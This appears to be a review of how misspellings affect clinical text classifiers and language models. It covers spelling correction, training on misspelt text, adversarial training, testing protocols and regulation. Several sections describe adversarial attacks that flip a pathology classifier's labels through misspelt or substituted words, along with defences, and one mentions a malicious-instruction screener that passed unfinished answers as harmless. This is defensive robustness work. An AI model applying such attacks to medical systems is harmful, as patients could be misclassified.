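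The artificial errors imitated faults from scanning and PDF text extraction, not typing. The researchers' formula also made errors less likely in long words, with a 7.5% chance in a four-letter word and a 5% chance in a nine-letter word. The test may therefore have underrepresented errors in the long medical terms that clinicians seem most likely to misspell. The correct labels came from keyword counts instead of expert judgement, which probably favours a classifier that also counts words.

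Hassan and colleagues repeated the experiment with BioBERT on 103 abstracts they had labelled by hand, all containing real extraction errors. Correction brought no clear improvement. They suggest that BioBERT can already recover most mildly damaged words from their pieces and the context. That would fit the small benefit on Lee and colleagues' abstracts, but not the large one on pathology records, which were also processed with BERT. With only 103 abstracts, the test could easily have missed a small benefit.

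### Drug names, abbreviations and negations

Drug names are easily miscorrected because many resemble each other. The misspelling "quindine" is one edit from both "quinidine", a drug for irregular heartbeat, and "quinine", a drug for malaria. A corrector that ignores context will choose whichever is more common in its training notes. The name of a new drug is at even greater risk because it isn't in the dictionary and may be close to a name that is. The corrector by Kim and colleagues can only produce words from its dictionary, so it could never restore the new name from a misspelling.

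Spelling software can mistake abbreviations for errors, and short ones are only one or two edits away from many other words. In the Brazilian patient histories, abbreviations were almost ten times as common as typos, so a corrector that spoiled one abbreviation in ten would have added nearly as many errors as there were typos. Tolentino and colleagues avoided this by first expanding abbreviations with more than 200 handwritten rules. These rules changed 770 words in the test, compared with 68 for the spelling corrector. But the rules have to suit the hospital. One turned "P/C" into "phone call", whereas British doctors commonly use "PC" for "presenting complaint".

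A spelling corrector can reverse a finding by changing a negation. "Afebrile" means "without fever", and if the corrector's dictionary contains "febrile" but not "afebrile", the nearest candidate is "febrile", the opposite of what the doctor wrote. The rule in the reliability layer that protects short words would stop the corrector from changing "no" or "nil", but would also stop it from fixing "now chest pain" when the doctor meant "no chest pain".

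LLMs can damage negations by rewriting the sentence around them. In the preprint by Sarwar and colleagues, an aged-care note says that two staff repositioned a sleeping resident, followed by "fluids given. nil problems settled ator". The last word is probably short for "at time of report", so the resident had received fluids, had no problems and was settled. Mixtral was told to correct only spelling mistakes, but its version ends "No fluid issues were settled or ator." This omits that the resident was given fluids and attaches "no" to "fluid issues" instead of "problems". When the researchers gave Mixtral the same note as a list of separate words, it lost the number of staff instead.

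A nurse who reads "quindine" can see the error and check the prescription. If the corrector has changed it to "quinine", the record looks normal, and only someone who knows the patient is likely to notice. The classifier should therefore use a separate, corrected copy, and clinicians should continue to see the original. Hassan and colleagues also advise keeping the raw text, correcting only the sources that need it, and logging the share of words changed in each document, since a sudden rise may mean that something went wrong earlier in the process.

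Other software also needs the original text. In Moni's study, a program for removing patients' names and other identifying details could not be trained on the preprocessed notes. A hospital that later buys a better spelling corrector can also benefit from it on old notes only if it has kept the words that clinicians typed.

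## Training and designing models to tolerate misspellings

A hospital can make its classifier more tolerant of misspellings instead of correcting its notes. It can train the model on misspelt text, train it on the misspellings that reduce its accuracy most, or choose a model that builds its representation of each word from the letters. All three methods helped in biomedical experiments, mostly with little or no loss of accuracy on clean text. But developers usually tested the models on the same kinds of error they had prepared them for, and real-word errors still cause problems for all three.

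### Adding misspelt copies of notes

The simplest method, called data augmentation, is to copy each training note, misspell some words in the copy at random, and keep the original label, so clinicians don't have to label anything new. The model then learns to label a note as heart failure whether it contains "dyspnea" or "dyspmea".

The method works better for subword models, which split words into pieces, than for word-count models. "Orthopnea" has 493 possible one-edit misspellings (9 omissions, 8 transpositions, 225 wrong letters and 251 insertions). A word-count model learns nothing about those missing from its training data, but a subword model may still learn to recognise "orth" followed by unfamiliar pieces.

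El Boukkouri and colleagues trained medical versions of BERT and CharacterBERT, their character-based model, on misspelt text. The task was again to classify how one clinical sentence related to another. Both models handled misspellings better when the training sentences contained them too than when only the test sentences did. This was a favourable case, because the same program had produced the errors in both sets. The misspelt training sentences also replaced the clean ones, so the experiment doesn't show how training on a mixture would affect accuracy on clean text.

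Training on misspellings helps less when the errors in use differ from those in training. Sperduti and Moreo describe a 2018 experiment on translation and grammatical labelling in which researchers trained models on one kind of artificial error, such as swapped letters, and tested them on others. Every model did noticeably worse on the kinds it had not trained on. Lu and colleagues trained a detector of misspelt drug names on artificial misspellings of names from a standard US list, and it did worse on real entries from nursing homes. They think the artificial errors probably differed from the ones that staff make.

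Developers can make the artificial errors more realistic. *A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models* (2026) describes a program that writes artificial patient records and gives each fictional staff member a different typo rate. But it places the typos at random, so it wouldn't imitate a doctor who misspells "tracheostomy" the same way every time. A hospital could imitate such habits more closely by inserting misspellings collected from its own notes.

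### Training on the most damaging misspellings

In adversarial training, a program searches for the changes to each training text that most worsen the model's predictions, and developers then train the model on the altered texts with their correct labels. Moradi and Samwald did this with the four BERT-based models they had already attacked, training each from its starting point on a mixture of original and altered texts. The table shows the results of training on misspellings, averaged over the four models. The altered test texts contained either misspellings or synonyms, and the article doesn't give separate scores for the two after training.

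| Task | Training texts | Clean test texts, before → after | Altered test texts, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the relation between a disease and a treatment | 2,919 | 90.8 → 92.6 | 71.2 → 84.0 |
| Comparing two sentences | 11,232 | 86.2 → 87.3 | 67.7 → 78.6 |
| Rating similarity | 675 | 87.3 → 89.0 | 68.4 → 77.5 |
| Labelling the role of a sentence in an abstract | 190,000 | 92.0 → 92.7 | 67.9 → 82.3 |
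| Answering research questions | 8,000 | 82.5 → 83.8 | 63.4 → 74.1 |

Training on misspellings recovered more than half of the performance lost on altered texts and slightly raised scores on clean texts. Moradi and Samwald suggest that clean scores rose because the altered texts served as extra training data. The figures fit this explanation, since clean scores rose least on the task that already had 190,000 training texts and most on the two with fewer than 3,000. A hospital with a large training set should therefore expect little improvement on clean notes.

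The protection may be weaker than it appears in the table. The researchers don't say whether they repeated the search on the retrained models. If they reused misspellings chosen to exploit the old models' weaknesses, a new search might find others that do more damage. They also didn't test the retrained models on ordinary typos.

### Removing the words an attacker would target

Fatehi and colleagues found that misspelling the names of three cancer categories lowered a convolutional network's F1 score on pathology reports. Their paper, *Towards Adversarial Attacks for Clinical Document Classification*, defends the network by removing the names of all the categories from its training text rather than training it on misspelt names. The network then has to rely on other words.

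| Test reports | F1, original network | F1, names removed |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.962 | 0.954 |
| Three category names misspelt | 0.923 | 0.958 |
| Every category name replaced with "breast" | 0.377 | 0.958 |

The defence caused about 10 extra errors in 1,272 reports on clean text and prevented about 45 when the three category names were misspelt. It would reduce errors overall only if more than about 18% of reports had their category names misspelt throughout, which is very unlikely to happen by accident. The defence makes more sense against someone who alters reports on purpose, since it almost completely prevented the damage from inserting "breast". It also protects only the listed names. If a typist misspells another word that the network relies on, removing the category names may even lead to more errors, because the network has fewer words to use.

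### Building words from characters

Character-based models keep part of a misspelt word's letter pattern, so they should tolerate misspellings without special training. In El Boukkouri and colleagues' sentence-comparison test, CharacterBERT had a median accuracy of 85.0% on clean text and BERT had 84.3%. When a program misspelt 40% of the words in the test sentences, the difference grew to about 5 percentage points. CharacterBERT remained more accurate when both models had also trained on misspelt sentences, so character-based design and training on misspellings can work together.

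Real records contain far fewer errors. If CharacterBERT's lead grows in proportion to the error rate, then with 5% errors it would be only about half a point larger than on clean text. Even so, the design loses little accuracy on clean text, where CharacterBERT scored 0.2 to 2.5 points higher than BERT on four of five medical tasks and 0.2 points lower on the fifth. By contrast, the older ClinicalELMo was less accurate on clean text than the other models in tests by Moradi and colleagues.

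CharacterBERT needs more computing time than BERT, mainly for its initial training. Training it on general or medical text took about 55 hours on 16 graphics processors, compared with 26.5 hours for BERT. Adapting it to a particular task took only 19% longer than adapting BERT, on average, and it ran slightly faster than BERT once trained. A hospital that starts from the published model would only need to adapt it.

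Newer research applies similar ideas to large language models. *TokSuite* (2025) reports that tokenizers that keep whole words as single tokens tend to be more vulnerable to typos than those that use smaller pieces. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) keeps ordinary tokens but adds information about their spelling. The model combines each token's usual embedding with embeddings of its first 16 bytes (one byte per unaccented letter), each marked with the byte's position. This adds almost no computation. The tokenizer would still split "dyspmea" differently from "dyspnea", but the pieces would carry information about the letters the two spellings share.

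Models can also read bytes directly instead of tokens. In *From Bytes to Ideas* (2025), a byte-based model spelt words out correctly 97.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a token-based one. But when asked to replace one word in a sentence with another, it succeeded only 21.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for the token-based model. These were general exercises with correctly spelt text, so they don't show which model would read a misspelt note better. They do suggest that a model can get better at handling letters while getting worse at handling words, which matters because most words in a medical record are spelt correctly.

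### Real-word errors

None of these methods works well on a misspelling that produces another real word. A character-based model, for example, cannot detect from the spelling alone that "ilium" is an error for "ileum".

Training on such errors can also do harm. If a program changes "no chest pain" to "now chest pain" in a training note but keeps the old label, the model learns to ignore a difference that sometimes changes the meaning. Developers can avoid this by discarding misspellings that are real words, but the model is then not trained on real-word errors. Those errors also affect newer models. When Joshi and colleagues had language models answer questions about medical notes, sound-alike words lowered the scores more than typos did, although typos did more harm in the two classification tasks.

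### Whether larger models make these measures unnecessary

The best evidence that hospitals may not need to retrain models comes from a recent test on real reports. *Improving Postpolypectomy Surveillance Decisions Using an Automated Analysis* (Zecevic, De Martino and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for deciding when patients who have had bowel polyps (growths that can become cancerous) removed need another examination. Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, extracts details from the colonoscopy and laboratory reports, and a separate program applies the British guidelines to them. The researchers gave Phi-4 instructions and examples but did not retrain it.

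The researchers then added between one and five errors to each report, including some in key terms such as "polyp", "adenoma" and "dysplasia". The F1 scores for the extracted details fell only modestly. Diagnoses remained stable, while sizes were the most sensitive to errors. Wrong sizes could still affect patients, because under the guidelines polyp size helps determine who needs another colonoscopy. The researchers report how typos affected the extracted details but not the final recommendations. Five errors are also few for a long report, since they would affect less than 2% of the words in a 300-word report.

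*Perceive and Calibrate* shows that other recent models can lose much more accuracy. The researchers asked models questions about medical images, with typos added. Accuracy on questions with a fixed set of answers changed as follows.

| Model | Clean questions | With typos |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 79.6% | 77.1% |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 70.7% | 66.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 73.9% | 66.8% |
| Lingshu-7B (medical) | 78.6% | 69.3% |
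| InternVL-3-9B | 75.7% | 59.3% |

The two commercial models lost the least, but size alone doesn't explain the results, because the model with nine billion parameters lost more than the two with seven billion. Medical training didn't protect against losses either. Lingshu was trained on images and questions from the same collection and still lost over 9 points. The questions were short, which may be why the losses were larger than with the colonoscopy reports.

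A large model is not reliably safer than a small one trained for the task. In tests by Joshi and colleagues, GPT's scores dropped sharply more often than BlueBERT's. A capable language model may make retraining unnecessary for long reports with few typos. The case for skipping retraining is weaker for short messages and for the small models that many hospitals can run on their own computers.

### Retraining compared with correction

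*CharBERT* (2020) compares the main remedies directly, though on general text. When most of the longer words were misspelt, BERT's performance fell by more than 30%. Adversarial training and running a spelling corrector before BERT each improved performance moderately. Performance fell least with CharBERT, a version of BERT that also uses characters. CharBERT's developers ran the comparison themselves, and misspellings were far more common than in medical records, so the results are weak evidence for which remedy a hospital should choose.

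The computation needed for retraining varies widely. Adding one misspelt copy of each note roughly doubles the training text. Adversarial training also requires searching every training note for changes that mislead the model. At the speed of Raja and Tuwani's program, searching their 8,067 training summaries would take about 37 to 75 hours on one graphics processor. Developers would have to repeat the search after retraining to find the new model's weaknesses.

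Labelled notes may be harder to obtain than computing time. Zecevic and colleagues first tried retraining a smaller model, but it didn't generalise well with the number of labelled reports they could obtain. A spelling corrector needs no diagnostic labels, and the same one can serve several classifiers. A dictionary-based corrector uses little computing time, while a large language model uses more because it has to process every note before the classifier does.

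Correcting misspellings is also easier to audit than retraining the model, because a corrector can log its edits. Retraining adjusts millions of numbers inside the model (BERT has about 110 million), and developers can't trace a note's changed label to any single one. They can compare the old and new models on the same notes, but this shows only where the labels differ. The colonoscopy tool avoids part of this problem because staff can inspect the details that Phi-4 extracted and the rules that produced the recommendation.

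A hospital that cannot retrain a model it has bought can still correct the text before giving it to the model. *Perceive and Calibrate* tested a version of this by having Qwen2.5-VL-7B correct questions before answering them. The model made ten parallel attempts at each correction, chose the one that best fitted the image, and then repeated the process. Correction raised accuracy in all four typo tests, but only by 0.2 to 2.7 percentage points, recovering about a quarter of the total accuracy lost to typos. For swapped letters, it produced about one more correct answer in 540 questions.

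A hospital that can retrain its model can use both methods, but it should train the classifier on text that has gone through the same corrector. The classifier can then learn to tolerate the errors the corrector misses and some of those it introduces. If the hospital later replaces the corrector, those errors will change, and the classifier may need retraining.

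## Testing a clinical classifier before and during use

A hospital can't predict from published results how its classifier will handle its staff's misspellings, because the effect depends on the model, the kind of text and the errors people make. It can find out by combining the designs of earlier studies into one test. No published study appears to have tried the whole procedure, but research supports many of the steps.

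| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Sample notes from every setting where the classifier will work | evidence |
| Measure the types and rates of errors in them | evidence |
| Insert similar errors at several levels | evidence that type and level matter; judgement on which levels |
| Have clinicians confirm that the meaning is unchanged | evidence |
| Run the unaltered notes several times | evidence |
| Report flip rate, accuracy change and direction of errors | evidence |
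| Break the results down by diagnosis, note type and patient group | evidence for kinds of text; mostly judgement for patient groups |
| Add a small worst-case test | evidence that random errors miss weaknesses; judgement on size |
| Run any spelling corrector on clean notes too | evidence |
| Monitor the classifier in use | mostly judgement |

### CheckList

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method for testing how language software behaves. An accuracy score is a single number for a whole set of labelled texts. With CheckList, testers list the abilities a task requires, such as handling negation or typos, and write up to three kinds of test for each. The medical examples below are invented.

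- A minimum functionality test uses simple texts with known answers. A classifier should not label "no history of heart failure" as heart failure.
- An invariance test makes a change that should leave the label alone, such as a typo, and counts how often the label changes anyway.
- A directional expectation test makes a change that should move the output in a known direction. Adding "I can't breathe" to a message should not make it less urgent.

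For the typo test, Ribeiro and colleagues swapped two neighbouring letters in tweets to airlines, for example turning "thanks" into "thakns". They counted a failure only if the sentiment label changed and the probability moved by more than 0.1, so their failure rates can be lower than the share of tweets whose label changed. The models were from 2019 and 2020, and their failure rates were 5.6% for Microsoft's commercial model, 10.2% for Google's, 10.4% for Amazon's, 5.2% for BERT and 3.8% for RoBERTa.

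BERT correctly labelled 91.5% of the film-review sentences that contained a negation, but it failed 84.8% of the simple sentences in the negation tests, such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." A clinical classifier with the same weakness could have a high accuracy score and still misread notes that rule out a disease.

A hospital can run an invariance test on thousands of notes without asking clinicians to label them. However, the test can't show which of two different labels is right, and a classifier that labelled every note "routine" would pass, so the hospital also needs some labelled notes.

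CheckList helps people find faults. In a two-hour trial with 18 participants, those who used its list of abilities and its templates found an average of 6.2 faults worth investigating, compared with 2.2 for those who worked unaided. A Microsoft team also used it to find new faults in a product the team had already tested extensively. Neither trial involved medical text. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) draws on CheckList to test language models that learn a task from examples in their instructions.

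### Preparing the notes

The sample should include every setting where the hospital plans to use the classifier. In *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data*, Hellemans, Stroobants and colleagues (2026) tested programs that remove names and other identifying details from Dutch notes. A model trained on one hospital's notes found 98.9% of the identifying text in 300 other notes from that hospital, but only 87.0% in 100 notes from general practice. The rate for a general-purpose language model fell from 84.2% to 60.8%. The study did not test classification or misspellings, but it shows that results from one setting can overstate how well a program works in another.

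Next, people need to read some of the notes and record each misspelling, the intended word and the writer. A dictionary check can speed this up but can't replace it. The hospital can then insert misspellings from its own list, using random letter changes only for words that have no recorded misspelling. Purely random changes may miss errors that people make. For example, the programs that Moradi and colleagues used never deleted the first or last letter of a word.

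If 1% of words in the local notes are misspelt, reasonable test levels might be 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%. The lowest level estimates everyday performance, and the others show how much worse the notes could get before the classifier fails. One version of the test notes should contain a single error per note, because in tests by Moradi and colleagues the first error did about as much harm as the next three. Another should misspell the same word at every mention, to imitate a writer's habitual error.

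Clinicians should then compare a sample of altered notes with the originals, without seeing the classifier's output. At least three should read each note, because the ten readers in the study by Moradi and colleagues agreed only moderately (kappa 0.51, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Those readers rarely thought that changing letters altered the meaning, but they judged that only 30% of samples kept their meaning after a program deleted, reordered, negated or replaced words. Clinicians should therefore read every note that contains an inserted real-word error.

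The hospital can also run the test in reverse by taking notes that already contain misspellings, correcting them by hand and comparing the classifier's labels for the two versions. This tests the classifier on errors people actually made, in the places where they made them. But if the notes are well typed, someone has to read many of them to find enough misspellings.

### Running the test and reporting the results

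If the classifier gives different answers to the same text, the hospital should run the unaltered notes several times, measure how often the answers change, and subtract that rate from the flip rate, as in the study of care recommendations. A developer who trains the model should also train it more than once to check that the result doesn't depend on a single run. Moradi and colleagues trained each of their models four times and found no significant difference between the runs.

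The main results in Delaunay's audit combine several tasks, but an appendix lists one small model's results (0.8 billion parameters) by task. The figures below come from 150 texts per task.

| Task | Change to the text | Accuracy change (points) | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency triage | typos in 20% of longer content words | −1.3 | 3% |
| Emergency triage | capitals and punctuation removed | +3.3 | 11% |
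| Comparing two sentences | typos in 20% | −12.0 | 17% |
| Comparing sentences chosen to mislead | typos in 10% | −2.0 | 13% |
| Comparing sentences chosen to mislead | typos in 20% | −16.0 | 28% |

Removing capitals and punctuation made triage more accurate overall but changed about one answer in nine. At the 20% level, the combined flip rate was 16%, but the rates for the three tasks were very different. Delaunay attributes the stability of triage to redundant clues in the vignettes.

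A hospital's report should give both measures and count the changes in each direction separately, such as messages that an urgency classifier moved from "urgent" to "routine" and those it moved the other way. It should use the labelled notes to check which changes were errors, and repeat the count for each diagnosis, type of note and patient group. This local breakdown may be the only evidence a hospital has about patient groups.

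If the hospital uses a spelling corrector, it should repeat the test with the corrector on, including a run on the clean notes, as in the four-run test described earlier.

### How many notes to test

The usual formula for estimating a percentage gives the number of notes as

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²,

where p is the expected flip rate, d is the margin of error and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. To estimate a flip rate of 2% to within 1 percentage point, the hospital needs

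3.8416 × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.01² ≈ 753 notes.

| Expected flip rate | Within 1 point | Within 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 381 | 1,522 |
| 2% | 753 | 3,012 |
| 5% | 1,825 | 7,300 |
| 10% | 3,458 | 13,830 |

The formula is approximate for rates this low. If 15 of the 753 notes flip, an exact calculation gives a range of about 1.1% to 3.3%.

If misspellings change no labels in a test of 300 notes, the true rate of changed labels could still be about 1%. At that rate, the chance of seeing no changes in 300 notes would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, and 10,000 similarly misspelt notes would have about 100 changed labels. When a test finds no changes, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3 divided by the number of notes.

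Results for small groups are much less certain. If 75 of the 753 notes come from patients who need an interpreter and none of those notes flips, the true rate in that group could still be about 4%. The hospital would need about 753 notes from the group to measure a 2% rate as precisely as in the whole sample. Rare labels cause the same problem. If 1% of messages are urgent, a random sample of 753 will contain only about seven or eight urgent messages, so the hospital should sample extra ones and report their results separately.

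The formula also assumes that notes are independent, but notes by the same doctor tend to contain the same misspellings. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of notes per doctor and ρ measures how similar the results are for notes by the same doctor. With 15 notes per doctor and a ρ of 0.05 (a guess), the factor is 1.7, which raises the required sample from 753 notes to about 1,280.

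The same formula applies to counting misspellings. Measuring a 1% error rate to within 0.2 percentage points takes about 9,500 words, or 125 notes of the average length in the Brazilian study. The sample must be larger if a few writers make most of the errors.

### A small worst-case test

Even a large test with random errors may never misspell the one word that a label depends on. A hospital could choose perhaps 50 notes about conditions it can't afford to miss and find the most influential words in each. It could then misspell one, two and then three of those words, using errors that staff or patients actually make. If a single common misspelling flips the label, the hospital needs to fix the problem before using the classifier. The risk in ordinary use is lower if it takes three. The hospital should keep these results separate from the random flip rate. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that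 CheckList is not directly suitable for worst-case security testing, so it can't replace this step.

Many search programs find influential words by deleting one word at a time, but this can fail when a note contains several clues to the same answer. In Delaunay's stroke vignette, the method ranked "glasses" above "slurred".

Delaunay also tested the method on notes where the words that should determine the answer were known. Each model was instructed to answer "immediate" if a note contained either of two code words, such as "velvet" or "cobalt". When words were deleted one at a time, only 64% of the top-ranked words were code words, compared with 98% for KernelSHAP, which deletes many combinations of words. A full analysis took 13 to 54 seconds per text on the faster models, so 50 notes would take less than an hour.

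### Monitoring in use

A test before launch can't cover misspellings that appear later, such as those of a new drug's name. The simplest check during use is to monitor the share of words missing from the classifier's vocabulary or from a medical dictionary. For example, a hospital's software might read 200,000 words a day, of which 1% are normally unknown. If unknown words occurred independently, the daily count would usually stay between about 1,910 and 2,090, so a count of 2,300 would be worth investigating. Real counts vary more because staff and patients change from day to day, so the hospital should set the limits from its own past data.

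The alert should also trigger when the number of unknown words falls, which may happen after a switch from typing to AI scribes. Neither the number of unknown words nor the rate of corrections reveals most real-word errors. A list of the most frequent corrections is also useful, because a new drug name that the corrector keeps changing would soon reach the top.

Software updates are another risk. Delaunay ran the decision models on a program called Ollama and found that one small model often changed its answers when it received two questions together. The problem disappeared after Ollama's update from version 0.40.13 to 0.40.16.

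The same update changed how Ollama calculated its confidence score. For one set of probabilities (0.896, 0.061 and 0.043), the old formula gives a confidence of 0.632 and the new one 0.844. If a hospital had a nurse check every case with confidence below 0.7, the update would have stopped this case from reaching the nurse, even though the probabilities were the same.

A hospital can catch such changes by keeping a fixed set of notes, both clean and misspelt, and running them through the classifier again after every update to it or its server. A new dictation or record system needs a different check, because it changes the incoming text. The hospital should collect a fresh sample of notes from the new system, count the errors in them and repeat the main test.

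Sending uncertain cases to a person is the best supported of these measures, though the evidence comes from experiments rather than hospitals. On clean triage vignettes, a four-billion-parameter model in Delaunay's audit was 98% accurate, and its few errors were almost all among its least confident answers, so a person reviewing those answers would have caught most of the errors. Confidence was much less reliable for identifying errors in the smallest and least accurate model. Delaunay did not report how well confidence identified errors on misspelt text. In the study of misspelt Reddit posts, uncertainty still helped to identify wrong answers, but it also rose for right ones.

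Cases the classifier fails to answer should also go to a person. In a test of software that screens for malicious instructions, one reasoning model reached its word limit before finishing on 39% of attacks and 3% of harmless queries, and the system treated every unfinished answer as harmless. A triage system that filed unfinished cases as "routine" could fail in the same way on long or confusing messages.

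None of the studies described here measured whether alerts about unknown words or spelling corrections caught wrong labels in a working hospital. All of these alerts may miss wrong labels that the classifier gives with high confidence. To find such errors, clinicians could read a random sample of messages labelled "routine". If they read 300 and find no emergencies, up to about 1% of such messages could still be emergencies.

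### What regulators require

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be accurate and robust throughout their lifetime, and developers must state their accuracy in the instructions. The systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, including those that arise when people use them. Misspelt notes seem to fit this description, but the article doesn't mention misspellings or set a maximum flip rate. It also requires protection against inputs designed to make a model fail, which could include deliberate misspellings.

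These duties do not apply yet because an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for emergency patient triage, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in regulated products. National Law Review lists medical devices among these products. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* reports that the amendment also creates a relief mechanism for particular sectors, so the duties for medical devices could still change. The EU's Medical Device Regulation already requires medical software to perform reliably and repeatably.

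In the United States, the main question is whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regards a program as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document, explains the four conditions under which a program is not a device:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
- It displays or analyses medical information, which can include symptoms and discharge summaries.
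- It supports a health professional's decision without replacing their judgement.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation.

A program that reads a note and offers a doctor several possible diagnoses could meet all four criteria for software that is not a device. A program that advises patients directly is a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026) gives another example of a device: software that analyses a patient's information to raise an alarm about sepsis or a stroke. FDA warns that in urgent situations people have less time to consider other information and are more likely to rely on the software. They may follow a wrong suggestion, or fail to act because the software raised no alert.

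To meet the fourth condition, FDA recommends that developers state the input quality the software needs and show users any "missing, corrupted, or unexpected" values. These recommendations don't mention misspellings, but a developer could reasonably apply them by displaying a warning such as "dyspmea: word not recognised". FDA doesn't review programs outside the definition of a device, so a hospital's own test may be the only independent check on how those programs handle misspellings.

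In 2021 the MHRA, the UK's medicines and devices regulator, joined the FDA and Health Canada in publishing ten principles for machine learning in medical devices. The principles call for tests under clinically relevant conditions that take account of important patient groups and the inputs a device receives, and for monitoring after release. They don't mention misspellings either. The National Health Service's clinical safety standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for organisations that use the software, require a log of possible hazards. A hospital could enter misspelt text in that log, with the measured flip rate as evidence of the risk.
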